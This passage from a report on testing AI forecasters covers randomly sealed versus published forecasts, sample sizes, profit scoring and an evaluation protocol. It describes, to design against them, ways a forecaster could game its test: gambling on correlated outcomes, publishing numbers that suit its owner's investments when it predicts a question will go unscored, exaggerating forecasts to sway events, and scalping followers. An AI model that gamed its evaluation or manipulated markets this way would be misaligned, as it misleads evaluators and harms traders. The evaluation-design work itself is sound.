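Publishing one forecast can move the market price for a question whose forecast is still sealed. If the company publishes a high chance of recession, traders may raise the price of a contract on a rate cut. The evaluator should therefore put related questions in the same half, although this leaves fewer independent comparisons. With groups of five questions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, a test needs 2.2 times as many questions as it would if the outcomes were independent. Tao and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using at most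 one question per real-world event.

Grouping related forecasts also guards against gambling. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can guess the winner of a presidential election and base all its other political forecasts on that guess. Half the time the forecaster will look brilliant, and an evaluator who treats those forecasts as independent will badly underestimate the role of luck.

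Other forecasters can also undermine a sealed forecast by publishing their own answers to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, since the first may then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Public AI forecasters already face this problem because several companies publish forecasts on the same events. Sealing one company's forecasts measures the effect of adding that company's forecasts to the others, which may be tiny even if AI forecasts as a group have a large effect. As with a lock-up, the company also has to refuse customers' requests for forecasts on sealed questions.

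Leaks by staff remain hard to detect from prices, because prices in the sealed half tend to move towards good forecasts anyway as news arrives.

If a test splits questions at random into published and sealed halves after a forecaster has committed to its answers, the forecaster can't know which half a question will be in. It may still guess correctly if, for example, the company always publishes its election forecasts. If only sealed questions count toward its score, it then has no reason to be accurate about elections and can publish whatever numbers suit its owner's investments without being penalized. Every question in the test should therefore have the same chance of publication.

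Some forecasts are too important to withhold. A company could publish every forecast about bank failures and leave that topic out of the test, but it should decide to do so before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise, it might publish all the alarming ones and leave only reassuring ones in the sealed half, which would make the comparison worthless.

### How many questions a test needs

To compare two equal groups with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

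15.7 × s² / δ²

questions in each group, where s is the standard deviation of whatever the evaluator is measuring. For events near 50%, s is 0.5. Price changes vary much less. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points for them.

| Effect of publication | Questions per group |
|---|---|
| Price moves by 3 points | 175 |
| Price moves by 2 points | 390 |
| Event frequency changes by 10 points | 390 |
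| Event frequency changes by 5 points | 1,600 |
| Event frequency changes by 2 points | 9,800 |
| Event frequency changes by 1 point | 39,000 |

A few hundred markets are enough to detect a modest effect on prices, as Rasooly and Rozzi showed with their random bets. Detecting a 2-point effect on events takes 19,600 questions in total. Metaculus's main bot tournament runs three times a year with 300 to 500 questions each time (Metaculus, 2026), so reaching that total would take 13 to 22 years. Small effects of this kind will usually go unnoticed, and a result of "no significant influence" from a few hundred questions is very weak evidence that forecasts have no effect on events.

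Sealing fewer forecasts would let readers see more of them, but it would weaken the influence test. If the company seals only 10%, it needs about 54,500 questions in total to detect the same 2-point effect.

Measuring skill takes far fewer questions. In the running example, where a correct forecast differs from the price by 20 points, 165 sealed questions give an 80% chance of detecting the edge of 0.04. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 about four times as many. The fourfold increase assumes the forecaster disagrees with the market by just as much when the edge is smaller. If the forecaster's probabilities are always correct, a smaller edge means smaller disagreements, which also add less noise, so halving the edge only doubles the number of questions needed.

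Comparing two good forecasters is harder. In spring 2026, Metaculus's professionals beat the bot team by 1.25 points over 99 shared questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions.

Simulated worlds could provide the large samples that real events can't. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test AI forecasts of cause and effect because researchers can reload a saved game and change exactly one thing. They could test a forecast's influence the same way, by showing it to the players in half of 20,000 replays. This would show whether a forecaster learns to exploit its influence, but not how strongly real voters or depositors react to forecasts.

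### Profit as a score

Prediction Arena, the contest in which AI models traded with real money, ranks them by account value, which Zhang and colleagues consider an objective measure. Profit's advantage is that it can take less data to detect. In the running example, 41 bets would be enough to show that the forecaster makes money, while it would take 165 questions to show that it has a Brier edge. But as noted earlier, even a forecast less accurate than the price can make money. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk.

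Scalping is another problem. The table breaks down the profit of a public forecaster that buys a contract at 50 cents, publishes a forecast of 0.70 and sells to its followers at 66 cents.

| True probability | Profit from selling at 66 cents | Average profit if held to settlement | Part that comes from followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16 cents | 20 cents | −4 cents |
| 0.50 | 16 cents | 0 | 16 cents |
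| 0.40 | 16 cents | −10 cents | 26 cents |

The evaluator can remove the followers' contribution by valuing each contract at its final payout, even if the forecaster sold it earlier. The third column of the example uses this method. The evaluator must wait longer for results, and the forecaster gets no credit for selling when real news has changed the odds. If the forecast also affects the event, the forecaster can profit from that influence even on a contract held to settlement.

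Scoring should use the price the forecaster actually paid. On the automated market maker with b at 1,000, moving the price from 50 to 60 cents takes 405 contracts at an average of 55 cents. If each contract is worth 70 cents, the expected profit is $61. A simulation that priced all 405 at 50 cents would give $81.

Limits on bet size also need to depend on how easily a market's price moves. Prediction Arena allowed each model to put up to 15% of its account into one market, or $1,500 at the start. That amount corresponds to a price move of about a third of a point in Ibrahim and Zaki's median Polymarket contract, but it would push the price from 50 to 89 cents in the small automated market. A better limit would be the amount that moves the price by one point, which is about $20 in the small market and $4,400 in the Polymarket contract.

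Founders' claims of large trading profits are hard to interpret without a record of every trade, the time of every published forecast, and the results of any other accounts the company ran.

### A protocol for a public forecaster

Suppose a company makes AI forecasts on 2,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions a year and agrees to the following test.

1. Before the first question, the company registers its name, the versions of its model and search tools, and its rules for choosing questions. It also lists any topics that are too important to withhold.
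2. For each question, the evaluator records the buying and selling prices, and the number of contracts on offer, throughout the hour before research starts. The average midpoint is m0. Foresight Arena and ForecastBench already store a price at a fixed time.
3. The company makes its forecast and stores each search result with its source, query and retrieval time, as ForecastGym does. It then posts a salted hash, as Foresight Arena's entrants do.
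4. A public random number, drawn after the company posts the hash, decides whether it publishes the forecast. Published forecasts go to everyone at once. None of the benchmarks described here randomises publication in this way.
5. The evaluator records prices in both halves a minute, an hour, a day and a week later. If the company trades, it also hands over its actual purchases and sales, which Prediction Arena already records for its models.
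6. When a question settles, the company discloses the forecast and the salt.

Each question stays in the sealed or published half until it resolves. Traders never see the company's forecasts on sealed questions, so the evaluator can compare even later updates with the market price at the time. On published questions, that price may already reflect the company's earlier forecasts.

The evaluator then reports three numbers. The table shows example values, assuming that every question resembled the running example and that events happened 70% of the time in the sealed half and 71% in the published half.

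| Number | Where it comes from | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Brier loss) | Sealed half | 0.210 | 0.199 to 0.221 |
| Edge over m0 | Sealed half | 0.040 | 0.029 to 0.051 |
| Influence on the event (a) | Difference between halves | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

The first two results are precise enough to show that the company beats the market. The third is too imprecise to be reassuring, because its interval includes 0.2, where a forecaster scored by plain Brier loss gains by exaggerating a forecast of 0.70 by nearly 7 points. The pass-through is much easier to measure. If price changes vary by 10 points, the same 2,000 questions are enough to estimate k to within about 0.04.

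One company would need many more years of data to measure its influence on events much more precisely. If ten companies ran the same test on different questions, their combined 20,000 questions would be enough to estimate their average influence to within about 0.06.
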